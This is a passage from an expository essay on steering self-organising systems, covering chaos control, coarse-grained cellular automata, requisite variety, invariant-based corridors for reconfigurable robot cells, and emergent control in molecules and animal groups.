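The method does require the breeder to predict roughly where the population will be one generation from now and how a change in r will affect it. She must also count the beetles in time. If each count reaches her five generations late, the deviation it shows will already have grown about 25-fold. A weaker version of Premise 2 therefore still holds: holding a system at an unstable point requires being able to predict it over the time it takes to measure and respond. Emergent systems can be predictable over that time even if nobody can say what they will be doing next month.

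Random disturbances also limit the method. The next correction cancels a disturbance if it is small enough. A larger one can push the population outside the window, and the breeder then has to wait for it to return. Ott and colleagues tested this on the Hénon map, a chaotic system with two variables. The state stayed near the fixed point except for occasional bursts, which were rarer when the noise was weaker.

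The breeder can estimate the fixed point, the slope and the response to r from past counts, without knowing the equation. This matters in the laboratory, where the exact equations are often unknown. Boccaletti and colleagues list experiments in which researchers controlled chaos in a vibrating metal ribbon, in lasers, in a chemical reaction and in a rabbit's heart.

The corrections can have side effects. In *Controlling chaos may induce new attractors in an optical device*, Gavrielides, Alsing and colleagues (1995) added this kind of control to the logistic map, which also serves as a model of some lasers, and found that it created a new fixed point. In the beetle cage, a breeder who applied her rule without any limit on Δr would create one at about 0.609. It would be unstable, and her limit of 0.05 removes it, but a controlled system still needs its own analysis because the corrections can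 change how it behaves.

The beetle example has only one variable, whereas emergence involves many components. Boccaletti and colleagues wrote in 2000 that controlling patterns in systems that extend through space was still an open question. The logistic map refutes Premise 2 as a general claim, but it doesn't show that anyone can steer a flock or a colony with equally small corrections.

### Systems that one can only simulate

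The other kind of unpredictability that fits real collectives is the need for simulation, which defines weak emergence. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if no method predicts it much faster than running it. Finding its state after a million steps takes about as much work as carrying out all million. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) describes Wolfram's view that most systems are irreducible as a conjecture, and looks for a robust formal definition of irreducibility.

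Even if Wolfram is right, irreducibility doesn't prevent control by feedback. The beetle breeder corrects what she sees along the way, so she never has to calculate generation 200 in advance. Irreducibility is more of a problem for a designer who has to choose the components' rules beforehand and wants to predict the result. But the designer may only need to predict the macro level, and irreducibility at the micro level doesn't always carry over to it.

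Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this on the elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black or white cells, and a cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule sets the middle cell's next colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

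For each rule, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for a simpler description on a larger scale. They divided the row into blocks of N cells, assigned each block a single value that leaves out some of the detail, and looked for a new rule that uses only the block values. The new rule counted as a success only if, for every starting row, one step of it gave exactly the same block values as N steps of the old rule.

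Rule 146 is one of their successes. A cell becomes black only if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The resulting patterns look random, but three black cells in a row can arise only from five in a row one step earlier, which need seven, which need nine. So if we divide the row into blocks of three and call a block black only when all its cells are black, a block is black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were black before.

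This gives a simple rule for the blocks, rule 128, under which every solid black stretch loses one block at each end per step. A stretch of 33 black blocks will be gone after 17 steps of rule 128, or 51 steps of rule 146. We can calculate this without a simulation, even though changing a single cell may alter the fine pattern without limit. The macro level of rule 146 is predictable whether or not the rule is irreducible, which nobody has proved.

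Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarser description for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour reversals. In their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), they suspect that limited computing power explains these failures.

The figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds because it includes some descriptions of little use. Rule 110 can imitate any computer, so it counts as irreducible. One coarser description of it merely reduces the 64 possible states of a six-cell block to 63. Another records only whether a block contains the sequence white, black, white, black, white, which the rule never produces, so every block is blank from the first step on. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call this prediction trivial.

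Rule 184, a simple model of traffic, is closer to what a designer would want. A car moves forward if the space ahead is empty and otherwise waits. The coarser description divides the road into blocks of two cells and keeps only the number of cars in each block. A block with no cars is empty road, one with a single car is mostly free-flowing traffic, and one with two is part of a jam. Someone who wants to know where the jams will be can follow these counts and ignore the individual cars.

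### When the macro level is enough

An observer/controller works with a few figures that describe the whole system, so these figures have to contain enough information. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) specifies when they do. A macro process is informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the complete micro history would. It is causally closed if every micro difference that matters to its future is already visible at the macro level. Rosas and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent. They compare causally closed levels to software. When a program computes c = a + b, the result depends on a and b, not on what individual electrons in the transistors are doing.

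Rosas and colleagues give the example of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule is picked at random and moves to the other chamber with a fixed probability. Suppose this probability is 1/2 and 30 of 40 molecules are in the left chamber. The number on the left then falls by one with probability 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 and rises by one with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. These probabilities depend only on how many molecules are on each side. According to Rosas and colleagues, someone who sets the number on the left therefore has as much control over later numbers as possible, and learning where each molecule is would not give her any more.

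A small change to the example breaks the closure. If ten of the molecules are sticky and never move, the number on the left falls with probability 1/4 when all ten are on the left, but 3/8 when all ten are on the right. A controller who knows only the number on the left would misjudge what happens next. She could fix this by counting the sticky molecules separately. Similarly, two ant colonies with equal numbers of ants on each branch of the bridge may develop differently if one has already marked the long branch, so a keeper would have to measure the trails as well as count the ants.

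Rosas and colleagues also discuss a type of model that researchers can use to simulate how refugees move between locations. Under certain conditions, researchers can predict later numbers of people at each location from the current numbers, without information about individuals. The computation required then depends mainly on the number of locations, not the number of people.

Causal closure doesn't make a system easy to control. A series of random coin tosses satisfies the definition, as pure noise does in one of Rosas and colleagues' examples, but fixing the result of one toss doesn't affect the next. The condition is also exact, and real systems may meet it only approximately. Rosas and colleagues note that their causal claims hold only if the micro description includes everything relevant; otherwise closure is only the best guess from the available data. Closure is built into the logistic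 map, where the next generation depends only on the present number, but in a real cage, a hundred young beetles and a hundred old ones may leave very different numbers of offspring.

### No general check in advance

A designer cannot write a program that takes any cellular automaton's local rules and reports whether the system will ever do something unacceptable. Israeli and Goldenfeld note that some automata can carry out any computation, so determining whether a starting pattern will ever die out amounts to determining whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

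In the 1990s, the mathematician Jarkko Kari proved a broader result about an automaton's limit set, which contains the patterns that can still occur after any number of steps, however large. A property of limit sets is non-trivial if some limit sets have it and others don't. Kari showed that no algorithm can decide, for every automaton, whether its limit set has a given non-trivial property. His theorem is the counterpart of Rice's theorem, which says the same about what computer programs compute. So designers have no general procedure for determining whether a forbidden pattern will eventually disappear for good.

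These theorems rule out a method that works for every rule, but particular cases can still be settled. A few lines of arithmetic proved that the beetles never leave their band, and a few cases were enough for rule 146. A designer who is free to choose the rules can pick ones she has a proof for. The theorems also assume an unlimited grid. A finite grid has finitely many states, so in principle one could check them all, but 300 cells already have more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

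Even without a proof, a controller can watch for the forbidden pattern and, when it appears, restore an acceptable state. This only helps if the harm is reversible and the controller is quick enough. Organic computing mostly relies on this approach. Kantert, Tomforde and Müller-Schloer write in *Addressing Challenges Beyond Classic Control with Organic Computing* that organic systems can learn their responses at runtime without an explicit model, but that as a result "good behaviour cannot be proven". They say that such systems can still be shown to work well in changing environments, but this evidence comes from testing and is not a guarantee.

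Kantert and colleagues also explain why the list of things to test is never complete. Devices join and leave a connected household while it is running, including some invented after the others were tested. Actions can take effect late, and one device's adjustment can change which settings are best for the rest. The beetle breeder avoids these problems because her equation stays the same.

### More disturbances than responses

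A controller that sees everything in time can still have too few responses. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby presented this principle as the law of requisite variety in his 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, where "variety" means the number of different possibilities. *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1958) related the law to a theorem by Claude Shannon about how much error a correction channel can remove from a message.

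Ashby explains the law through a game, which the online post *Cybernetics • Requisite Variety* reproduces. Two players, the disturbance and the regulator, have a table of outcomes. The disturbance picks a row, and the regulator, seeing the row, picks a column. The cell where they meet gives the outcome. The regulator tries to get a particular outcome every time.

Suppose a lift controller in an office building faces 64 patterns of passenger demand and has 8 dispatching plans. The outcome is the average waiting time in whole seconds, and no two patterns lead to the same waiting time under the same plan. However the controller assigns plans to patterns, it must use at least one plan for 8 or more patterns, because 64/8 = 8. Those patterns give different waiting times, so at least 8 waiting times remain possible. In logarithms to base 2, the demand patterns have 6 bits of variety and the plans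 remove at most 3, which leaves at least 3.

If the building's manager wants a waiting time of exactly 30 seconds for all 64 patterns, the controller would need 64 plans, not 8. If she accepts anything from 26 to 33 seconds, the range contains 8 values, and 8 plans may be enough. A controller may therefore be able to keep a system within a corridor even when it can't hold it at a single set point. This isn't guaranteed, because the law gives only the minimum number of different waiting times. Depending on the table, the 8 that remain could be spread between 10 seconds and 5 minutes.

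A breeder who can change the growth rate only in steps of 0.01 faces a similar limit, because she usually can't choose the exact correction that would put the population on the fixed point. But with three settings, 3.89, 3.90 and 3.91, she can keep the population within about 0.001 of 0.744 once it is that close.

The law's arithmetic assumes, among other things, that the regulator knows the disturbance before it responds. If the regulator has only partial information, or gets it too late, more outcomes remain possible. The law also gives every disturbance equal weight regardless of probability, so a pattern of demand that occurs once in ten years counts as much as the Monday morning rush. A manager who can tolerate rare failures may therefore need fewer plans than the law implies.

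The assumption that matters most for self-organising systems is that different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response. Many systems absorb part of a disturbance before any regulator acts. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this buffering and subtracts it along with the regulator's variety. The regulator therefore needs fewer responses when the components correct more among themselves. If the lifts' local rules even out small differences in demand, so that the 64 patterns have only 8 distinct effects, then 8 plans could be enough to hold the waiting time at a single value.

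## How can a corridor leave components free to adapt?

The beetle breeder kept her population within a band without forecasting it. Software engineers at the University of Augsburg applied a similar idea to machines that configure themselves. Hoffmann and colleagues propose a corridor for factory robots, which a developer defines by specifying only what makes a state acceptable. When a failure pushes the robots out of the corridor, they reorganise until they are back inside.

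Güdemann, Ortmeier and Reif had a practical reason for setting limits. In *Formal Modeling and Verification of Systems with Self-x Properties*, they studied a robot cell that reacts by itself to failures and new goals. They found that this ability makes the cell more robust but endangers its correctness, because the cell can reassign its own tools wrongly.

### A condition instead of a list

Nafz, Seebach and colleagues (2011), in *Constraining self-organisation through corridors of correct behaviour*, call their method the restore invariant approach. The developer writes a condition, the invariant, that is true in all functional states, in which the system can do its job, and false in all reconfiguration states, in which it must reorganise first. The condition is called an invariant because it is meant to always hold, although failures will break it from time to time.

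A single formula states what reorganisation has to achieve:

□(¬INV → ◇(INV ∨ Θ))

The box means "at every moment from now on", and the diamond means "now or at some later moment". So whenever the invariant fails, either it will hold again at some point or Θ will be true. Θ is an exception that the developer has to define. If Θ is never true, the formula requires every repair to succeed, which no real machine can guarantee once its spare parts run out. If Θ is true whenever the search finds nothing, even a very poor search meets the requirement. Nafz and colleagues usually choose something in between, based on whether the system still has enough redundancy. However Θ is defined, the formula prescribes a property of the result and leaves open which configuration the system will choose.

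### Six ways to run a robot cell

The Augsburg group's standard example is a production cell in which three robots drill a hole in each workpiece, insert a screw and tighten it. Carts carry the workpieces between the robots. Each robot has all three tools and could do the whole job, but normally does only one task because, as Hoffmann and colleagues explain, changing tools takes much longer than using them.

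Nafz, Steghöfer and colleagues (2013), in *Formal modeling and verification of self-\*, systems based on observer/controller-architectures*, give this cell an invariant with two parts:

1. For every task that a workpiece in the cell requires, some robot has that task.
2. Every robot has a working tool for its task.

If all the tools work, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 allocations satisfy the invariant:

| Allocation | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
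|---|---|---|---|
| A | drill | insert | tighten |
| B | drill | tighten | insert |
| C | insert | drill | tighten |
| D | tighten | drill | insert |
| E | insert | tighten | drill |
| F | tighten | insert | drill |

Suppose the cell is running allocation A when robot 1's drill breaks. Allocations A and B need that drill, so four remain. If robot 2's drill also breaks, C and D become impossible, leaving E and F, in which robot 3 drills. If robot 3's drill breaks too, no allocation satisfies the invariant.

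The cell has nine tools, and if any two break, at least two allocations remain possible. Only 6 of the 84 possible sets of three broken tools stop the cell, either because every robot has lost the same tool or because one robot has lost all its tools. For more complicated systems, Hoffmann and colleagues recommend a technique that calculates the smallest combinations of failures that cause a standstill. They add that it matters where the spare tools are. A robot with three drills can lose two and carry on, but if no other robot can drill, the whole cell stops when that robot breaks down.

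### How the robots find a new allocation

The first step is to detect the violation. Each robot can monitor the second part of the invariant by itself, because that part concerns only its own task and tools. A robot that has broken down completely can't report anything, so in the decentralised version that Nafz and colleagues describe, neighbours regularly exchange "alive" messages and infer that something is wrong when a robot goes silent.

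The robots then search for a new configuration. Robot 1 can't replace its drill alone, so it forms a coalition and asks a neighbour to join. If robot 2 joins, the two can swap tasks, which changes the cell from allocation A to C. The carts must then take each workpiece to robot 2, then robot 1, then robot 3. If robot 1 swaps with robot 3 instead, the cell changes to F. Allocations D and E would require all three robots to change tasks.

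The same procedure works in a long production line, where no machine has information about all the others. In an example from Nafz and colleagues, machines 2, 3 and 4 carry out steps N, M and O, and machine 3 loses the ability to do M. Machine 3 first contacts machine 2, which can do only N and O, and then machine 4, which can do M. Machine 4 takes over M, and machine 3 takes over O. Machine 2 then has to send its workpieces to machine 4, and machine 5 has to accept them from machine 3. The rest of the line carries on as before, and the coalition dissolves. If the nearest machine that can do M is further away, the coalition has to grow until it reaches that machine, which makes the repair slower and more complicated.

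A central program that tracks the state of every machine could do the search instead, for instance with a constraint solver, which looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions. But the whole line would then depend on that program, which could fail or become a bottleneck.

The last step is to check the result before any machine uses it. Search methods that imitate evolution or learn from experience can return wrong answers, so a short program, the result checker, tests each proposal against the invariant. Suppose the search proposes that robot 1 insert while robots 2 and 3 both drill. The checker finds that no robot would tighten the screws, blocks the proposal and reports the problem to the search. There are 27 ways to give each robot one of the three tasks, and only four of them pass after the first drill breaks. Testing a proposal takes a few comparisons, however complicated the search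 was.

### What the proof covers

Nafz and colleagues present a proof that the cell never processes a workpiece wrongly. At any moment, every workpiece in the cell has gone through its steps so far in the right order, and every workpiece that has left has gone through all of them.

The proof treats the robots and the control layer separately. Each robot guarantees that it will process workpieces correctly, not change its own task assignment, and stand still during a reconfiguration until the layer releases it. It relies on the layer not to reassign it while it is working. The layer guarantees that the invariant holds whenever it releases a robot, and it relies on the robots not to restart too early.

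The two sides can rely on each other without circular reasoning because every guarantee holds at the start, and the first component to break one would have to do so while its own conditions still held. The separate proofs show that no component does this. A general theorem extends this reasoning to any finite number of components. A single proof covers all identical robots and remains valid when robots join or leave a running cell.

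The proof assumes little about the environment. Tools may break at any moment and technicians may repair them, but only the robots and the layer may change a robot's task or internal data. The model must also describe the real machine correctly. If a blunt drill registers as working, the cell satisfies its invariant and still ruins workpieces. Evidence from real factories would help, but Hoffmann and colleagues ran their cell in a simulation. Würtz and colleagues noted that all three papers in their 2010 journal issue on organic computing were likewise limited to simulations.

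The proof also doesn't show that the cell will find a new allocation. A cell that has stopped for good never processes a workpiece wrongly, so it satisfies the property. Computer scientists distinguish safety, which means that nothing bad ever happens, from liveness, which means that something good eventually happens. Nafz and colleagues prove only safety. The result checker can block a bad proposal, but it can't make the search end. To prove that production always resumes, they would have to assume a limit on how often failures occur, because each failure uses up some of the cell's redundancy.

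### Control without knowing the allocation

The proof holds for allocations C, D, E and F. The allocation that follows the first broken drill may depend on the neighbour that robot 1 asks first, or on random numbers in a search program, but the engineer doesn't need to know either. The cell is therefore another counterexample to Premise 2 of the three-line argument.

Nafz and colleagues also express the invariant as a condition on the current state, so that the cell doesn't have to forecast its own behaviour. If the condition covered the whole future course of events, the cell would have to predict its own actions before it could tell whether it had violated the invariant.

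The engineer still has to know in advance that every allocation that satisfies the invariant leads to correct processing. This is easy to show for this cell, because each workpiece gets all three treatments if every task has a robot with a working tool and the carts follow the required order. It is harder for a lift system, because nobody can tell just from reading a set of dispatching rules whether they will make the lifts bunch. A result checker would have to simulate the rules before approving them, or the controller would have to try them out and monitor the results. The guarantee is therefore easiest to obtain where the behaviour of the whole can be derived from the configuration without simulation, and by Bedau's definition such behaviour isn't weakly emergent.

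It is also doubtful whether the new allocation in the robot cell is emergent. If a central solver chooses it, De Wolf and Holvoet's definition excludes it, because the solver has a plan of the whole. In a long line that repairs itself through coalitions, each leader knows only its own members, so the overall arrangement can form without any robot having a plan of it. With only three robots, a coalition soon includes all of them, and its leader then knows about every robot in the cell. A corridor permits emergence, but whether any occurs depends on how the components search.

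The group's other case study, an autonomous virtual power plant, involves more forecasting. This is a program that schedules many small generators together. Its invariant requires each generator's planned output to stay within the generator's limits and change no faster than the generator can manage. For solar and wind plants, the plan must also match the predicted output. The program can keep the grid stable only if its forecast of demand is good enough and the generators have enough capacity. It needs to predict the weather and demand, but nobody has to predict which valid schedule it will choose.

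### Target space and acceptance space

An invariant says only whether a state is acceptable, but some acceptable states are better than others. Schmeck and colleagues (2010), in *Adaptivity and Self-organisation in Organic Computing Systems*, classify systems as robust, adaptable or adaptive. Schmeck's talk *Organic Computing – Controlled Self-organisation* (2008) defines these terms by dividing a system's possible states into regions:

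- The target space contains the states that meet the goals completely.
- The acceptance space contains the states that are good enough by a threshold that the user sets.
- The survival space contains the states from which control actions can bring the system back to the acceptance space.
- The dead zone contains the states from which no control action can do so.

The owner of the robot cell might set one task per robot as the target but still accept slower production, in which a robot does two or three tasks and changes tools in between. Each of the three tasks could then go to any of the three robots, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 acceptable allocations instead of 6. One broken drill would leave 18 of them, and two would leave 9. The difference matters most when a whole robot fails, because requiring one task per robot then leaves no acceptable allocation, while accepting slower production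 leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Three broken drills put the cell in the dead zone under either rule, until somebody fits a new drill.

A system is robust against a disturbance if the disturbance leaves it in the acceptance space. It is adaptable if the disturbance pushes it out but outside control can bring it back, and adaptive if it returns on its own. In allocation A, the cell is robust against the loss of robot 3's drill, because that drill is not in use. It is adaptive with respect to the loss of robot 1's drill, because the loss interrupts production and the robots then reorganise themselves.

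### How much the cell decides for itself

Schmeck and colleagues also wanted to measure how much of a system's configuration has to come from outside. Schmeck's talk defines the degree of autonomy as

α = (Vi − Ve) / Vi

Vi is the logarithm of the number of internal configurations, and Ve is the logarithm of the number of settings that people can choose from outside. Both are in bits if the logarithms are to base 2. The degree of autonomy is thus the share of internal variability that nobody outside has to set.

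The intact cell has six allocations, so Vi = log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Suppose a supervisor decides which robot drills, and the robots divide the other two tasks between themselves. She has three options, so Ve = log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The degree of autonomy is (2.58 − 1.58)/2.58, or about 0.39.

The degree would be 0 if the supervisor chose the whole allocation and 1 if she could choose nothing. Schmeck calls a degree of 1 undesirable because it rules out control from outside. The degree can even be negative. A control panel with eight settings for the six allocations would give about −0.16, because the supervisor would have to make more decisions than if she chose the allocation directly.

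Schmeck's talk adds a dynamic degree of autonomy, which counts the control actions that actually occur. If the cell's own control layer issues 50 bits of instructions in a week and the supervisor issues 2, this degree is (50 − 2)/50 = 0.96. The talk defines controlled self-organisation as combining a small static degree of autonomy with a high dynamic one. Presumably this means people could decide a great deal but rarely do.

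One weakness of the measure is that it depends on which configurations are counted. If all 27 possible proposals count, and not just the six valid allocations, the same supervisor leaves the cell with a degree of about 0.67. Another weakness is that the measure gives only a share and does not measure how much there is to decide. After two drills have broken, the supervisor can no longer choose who drills. If only the valid allocations count, Ve is then 0 and the degree rises to 1, although the cell has only two allocations left.

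### If nobody can write the condition

A corridor requires someone to define what is acceptable. This is easy in the robot cell, because the work plan lists the three steps. Tomforde and colleagues describe harder cases, such as groups that newcomers can join at any time. Nobody knows the newcomers' internal workings, and some may misbehave on purpose.

The Augsburg method can handle components with unknown internals to some extent, because its proofs use only each component's outward behavior. A robot from another manufacturer could join the cell if it processed workpieces correctly, kept to its assigned task and stood still when told to. Somebody would have to verify or enforce this behavior. If the robot kept drilling during a reconfiguration, the proof would no longer apply, even if all the other robots behaved correctly.

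An incomplete condition can still be useful, as long as people remember what it leaves out. The cell's invariant ensures that every workpiece gets a hole and a tight screw. But the robots could scratch every workpiece without violating it, because it doesn't cover scratches.

### What happens outside the corridor

An invariant is restored only after it has failed, so the system may behave unacceptably until the repair is finished. The robots stop during the repair, which loses some production but avoids damaging workpieces. Generators can't simply stop, so they follow their old schedule until the new one is ready, while a faster mechanism adjusts their output to even out small deviations.

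Every system that uses the method therefore needs something safe to do while it waits. Some machines have no such option, and Hoffmann and colleagues admit that their form of reorganisation is unsuitable for real-time critical behaviour. A robot arm about to hit a person needs a separate, faster control. Coalitions let machines outside the affected stretch keep working, but they don't remove the interruption.

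It would be better to react before behaviour becomes unacceptable. Nafz and colleagues list "soft corridors" as future work, in which a violation leads to a graded response instead of immediately triggering a reconfiguration. The distinction between target and acceptance space suggests one way to grade the response. A robot whose drill was wearing out could request a swap once the cell left the target space, while the holes it drilled were still acceptable.

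### When every robot is right and the cell is wrong

Suppose all three robots are inserting screws with working tools, and none is drilling. A robot that checks only its own tool finds nothing wrong. Conditions that each component can monitor by itself may therefore fail to secure what the whole system needs. *Controlling self-organising software applications with archetypes* calls ensuring such global properties difficult. Its solution is to give identical software agents copies of the same template, which they interpret while running, so that any system they form meets the set goals by construction.

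Nafz and colleagues link each machine to its neighbours instead. A machine's role specifies where its workpieces come from, which steps it applies and where the workpieces go next. The invariant requires the receiving machine to have a role that lists the sender as its source. A coalition may then rearrange a continuous stretch of the line, as long as the connections at both ends still fit. In the example with machines 2 to 5, everything after machine 5 receives the same half-finished product as before.

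Nafz and colleagues say one can prove that restoring the invariant inside the coalition restores it for the whole system, as long as nothing else has failed in the meantime. If something has, the affected machines form another coalition, and coalitions that meet merge. The assumption that nothing else fails is reasonable when failures are rare and independent, but less so when a single cause, such as a power cut, disables many machines at once.

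Some global properties don't break down into links between neighbours. Every generator can stay within its own limits while total output falls short of demand. The virtual power plant therefore has a layer that calculates all the generators' schedules together, which gives up part of the decentralisation that coalitions preserve.

### A corridor with room for one

If only one allocation satisfies the invariant, the corridor amounts to a complete specification. This can happen in the robot cell even with the current invariant. Each of the nine tools either works or doesn't, so the cell has 2⁹ = 512 possible conditions. At least one allocation is possible in 247 of them, and exactly one in 150. Most of those 150 involve four or more broken tools, so a well-maintained cell will rarely be in one of these conditions. But a designer could also impose such a narrow corridor from the start by adding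 the requirement that robot 1 always drills and robot 2 always inserts, which would leave only allocation A.

The objection is correct about that designer's cell, but not about corridors in general. The original invariant takes two sentences and covers all 512 conditions. To specify the cell's behaviour completely, a designer would have to choose an allocation in advance for each of the 247 workable conditions, and start again if the owner bought a fourth robot. When a failure leaves only one allocation, the robots have no choice about the result, but they can still adapt because they have to find that allocation themselves.

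A corridor can therefore be narrow because it allows few configurations at a given moment, or because there are few conditions in which it allows any. Allowing fewer configurations usually also reduces the number of workable conditions, much as one would expect from the law of requisite variety. If the designer adds only the rule that robot 1 always drills, the intact cell still has two possible allocations, but the number of workable conditions falls from 247 to 112.

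## Can a collective be steered through its own interactions?

A robot cell with an invariant has to detect when the invariant fails, and an observer/controller has to detect when the lifts bunch. Both compare the system with a goal and intervene. An engineer could instead change the rule every lift follows, for instance by making a lift wait whenever another is just ahead of it and moving in the same direction. If this works, the lifts stay spread out even though nothing measures how they are spread.

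Dittrich and Kreyssig call this approach emergent control and offer it as a way out of the paradox. The user states a goal for the macro level, and a translator, which may be a program or a person, turns it into rules or settings for the components. The components follow their rules, and their local actions produce the behaviour the user wanted. Nothing corrects the macro level while the system runs, unless the user looks at the result and changes the goal. Since the components get their instructions beforehand, the system counts as self-organising under De Wolf and Holvoet's definition until the user next intervenes.

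### Two rules that replace a controller

The simplest example in *Emergent Control* is a vessel in which the number of molecules, x, should stay at a target, xᵣ. A feedback controller counts the molecules and adds or removes some in proportion to the error:

dx/dt = k(xᵣ − x)

The left side is the rate at which x changes, and k determines how strongly the controller reacts. With a target of 2,500 and k = 0.1 per minute, a controller that counts 2,000 molecules adds more at a rate of 50 per minute. If it counts 3,000, it removes them at the same rate.

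The local version doesn't count anything. It has two reaction rules:

1. New molecules appear at a constant rate k₁.
2. Each molecule vanishes at a rate k₂, regardless of the others.

With x molecules in the vessel, k₂x of them vanish per minute on average, so

dx/dt = k₁ − k₂x

Multiplying out the controller's equation gives dx/dt = kxᵣ − kx, so the two equations are identical if k₁ = kxᵣ and k₂ = k. In the example, 250 molecules appear and a tenth of those present vanish each minute. The number therefore rises by 50 per minute when there are 2,000 molecules, because 200 vanish, and falls by 50 when there are 3,000, because 300 vanish. If someone removes 500 molecules, the number climbs back to 2,500, although no molecule carries any information about the target.

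The local rules correct errors because total losses grow with the number of molecules. Dittrich and Kreyssig relate this to "programming by equilibria", a method by Christian Tschudin and Thomas Meyer. Tschudin and Meyer chose the rules of a communication protocol so that the desired behaviour was an equilibrium, and the system returned to it after a disturbance.

This works only if the translator has the right numbers. If the molecules really vanish at a rate of 0.125 per minute, the population settles at 250/0.125 = 2,000, and nothing in the vessel measures the shortfall. The simple controller would also settle at 2,000 if an unexpected leak removed an extra 0.025 of the molecules per minute. But that controller uses a count of the molecules, so an engineer could extend it to keep raising the inflow until the count reached 2,500.

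### The same task on a grid

The equations are identical for both methods, so they can't show which is better. Dittrich and Kreyssig simulated both on a 100 by 100 grid whose fields were each empty or held one molecule. The target was 2,500 molecules for the first 30 steps and 5,000 after that.

They set k to 1, so under the local rules every molecule vanished at each step, and each empty field gained a molecule with a probability of 1/4. If the deletions come first, all 10,000 fields are empty when the refilling starts, and about 2,500 of them gain a molecule, give or take a few dozen. This explains why the local rules reached the target almost at once. It also explains why the rules needed so many operations. Even when the number of molecules is already right, they delete and replace about 2,500 per step, which takes about 5,000 operations, or about 10,000 once the target has doubled.

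The feedback controller counted the molecules in the last 83 columns and estimated the total from them. It then added or removed molecules at the left edge of the grid to make up the difference from the target, and the molecules spread by random movement. The total took at least 20 steps to come acceptably close to the target of 2,500 and kept oscillating around it. The oscillation became stronger after the target rose to 5,000. Dittrich and Kreyssig conclude that feedback tends to need fewer resources but also tends to become unstable in large, decentralised systems.

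The test supports a narrower conclusion because the local rules acted on every field at once, while the controller could act only at one edge and saw the effect late. The delay probably caused much of the oscillation, and a controller that could add molecules anywhere might have done far better. The local rules also benefited at step 30, when all 10,000 fields switched to the new probability at the same moment. Dittrich and Kreyssig note that new rules hardly ever reach all parts of a real distributed system at once, and that the transition can cause oscillation or chaos. Their figures for control effort, however, favor feedback because they leave out the controller's measurements. They call the comparison "not convincing yet".

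It is also doubtful that anything emerged on the grid. With k = 1, a separate random draw determines each field's content, so the molecules don't interact and the macro level is just their sum. Dittrich and Kreyssig acknowledge that they are less strict about emergence in this example. The example shows that a system can hold a target without a controller, but it doesn't show that control leaves emergence intact.

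### A setting that only simulation could find

Their other example involves real interaction. It uses the seceder model, a population in which each object is a number. At every step, the program draws three objects at random and picks the one furthest from their average. It copies that object with a small random change, and the copy replaces a random member of the population. If the three are 1, 2 and 9, their average is 4 and their distances from it are 3, 2 and 5, so the program copies the 9, perhaps as 9.3. Unusual objects are copied more often, and the copies resemble the originals. Even a population of all zeros soon splits into clusters.

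Suppose a user wants three clusters and doesn't care where they are or which objects belong to them. The copying rule contains nothing about clusters. Their number depends on the size of the population, but nobody has derived the relation mathematically. Dittrich and Kreyssig ran the model at many population sizes, plotted the number of clusters for each, and used the curve to find the population size that produces the desired number. The user sets only the population size, and the interactions between objects determine where the clusters form and which objects belong to them.

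This is better evidence against the three-line argument than the molecules are. The clusters arise from interactions, and the only known way to find out how many will form is to run a simulation. A critic who defends Premise 2 by saying that control requires predicting the outcome without simulating it has to explain why the user can still choose the number. The choice is approximate because the model involves chance, so a particular run may form more or fewer clusters than the user chose.

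Dittrich and Kreyssig also say that feedback offers no straightforward way to achieve this goal. Counting clusters is relatively easy, but a controller that finds too few has no obvious way to make more. Once somebody has the curve, though, a controller could count the clusters and enlarge or shrink the population accordingly. Dittrich and Kreyssig themselves suggest combining the two kinds of control.

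The hard part of emergent control is translating a goal into rules. A designer can sometimes derive the rules by hand, as with the molecules. Otherwise she can copy a solution from nature, work backward from experimental results, or use artificial evolution to search for rules. According to Dittrich and Kreyssig, each method can find only some of the possible rules, and there is little theory behind any of them.

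### A few members who know the way

A designer who can't change every component's rules may still be able to add a few components of her own. *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move* (Couzin, Krause and colleagues, 2005) studies a natural version of this, in which only some members of a school or herd know where food is or which route to take.

In their computer model, each animal turns away from neighbours that are closer than a minimum distance. If nobody is that close, it moves towards the neighbours within six times that distance and aligns itself with them. Let d be the direction that results from these rules, as an arrow of length 1. An informed animal also has a preferred direction g, another arrow of length 1, and heads in the direction of

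d + ωg

The weight ω sets how much the preference counts compared with the neighbours. If the neighbours draw an informed animal east and it prefers north, ω = 0.5 gives a heading about 27 degrees north of east, and ω = 1 gives 45 degrees. The animals don't signal, and none of them can tell which of the others are informed, or whether any are.

Larger groups needed a smaller share of informed animals to travel in the preferred direction with a given accuracy. In sufficiently large groups, a very small share was enough for nearly perfect accuracy. Couzin and colleagues mention that about 5% of the bees in a honeybee swarm can guide it to a new nest site.

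Increasing the weight can also break up the group. In groups of 50, the weight mattered little when only one animal was informed, because it had little influence at any weight. It also mattered little when 25 were informed, because they led the group accurately even with a low weight. With five informed animals, a higher weight made the group more accurate but also more likely to split. A designer who programs five robots to give their own direction a high weight may therefore leave much of the herd behind.

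When all the informed animals agree, their preference fixes the group's direction in advance, but the group still determines its own shape and the positions of its members. For example, informed animals tend to end up at the front, although nobody assigns them that place.

The group decides much more of the outcome when informed animals disagree. Couzin and colleagues simulated groups of 100 in which five animals preferred one direction and five another. When the two directions were close together, the group took the average, which none of its members preferred. When they were far apart, it chose one at random. When six animals preferred one direction and five the other, and the angle between the directions was large enough, the group took the majority's direction, although no animal had counted the two sides. When two subsets of ten differed only in how accurately their members knew the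 way, the group could pick the more accurate subset's direction.

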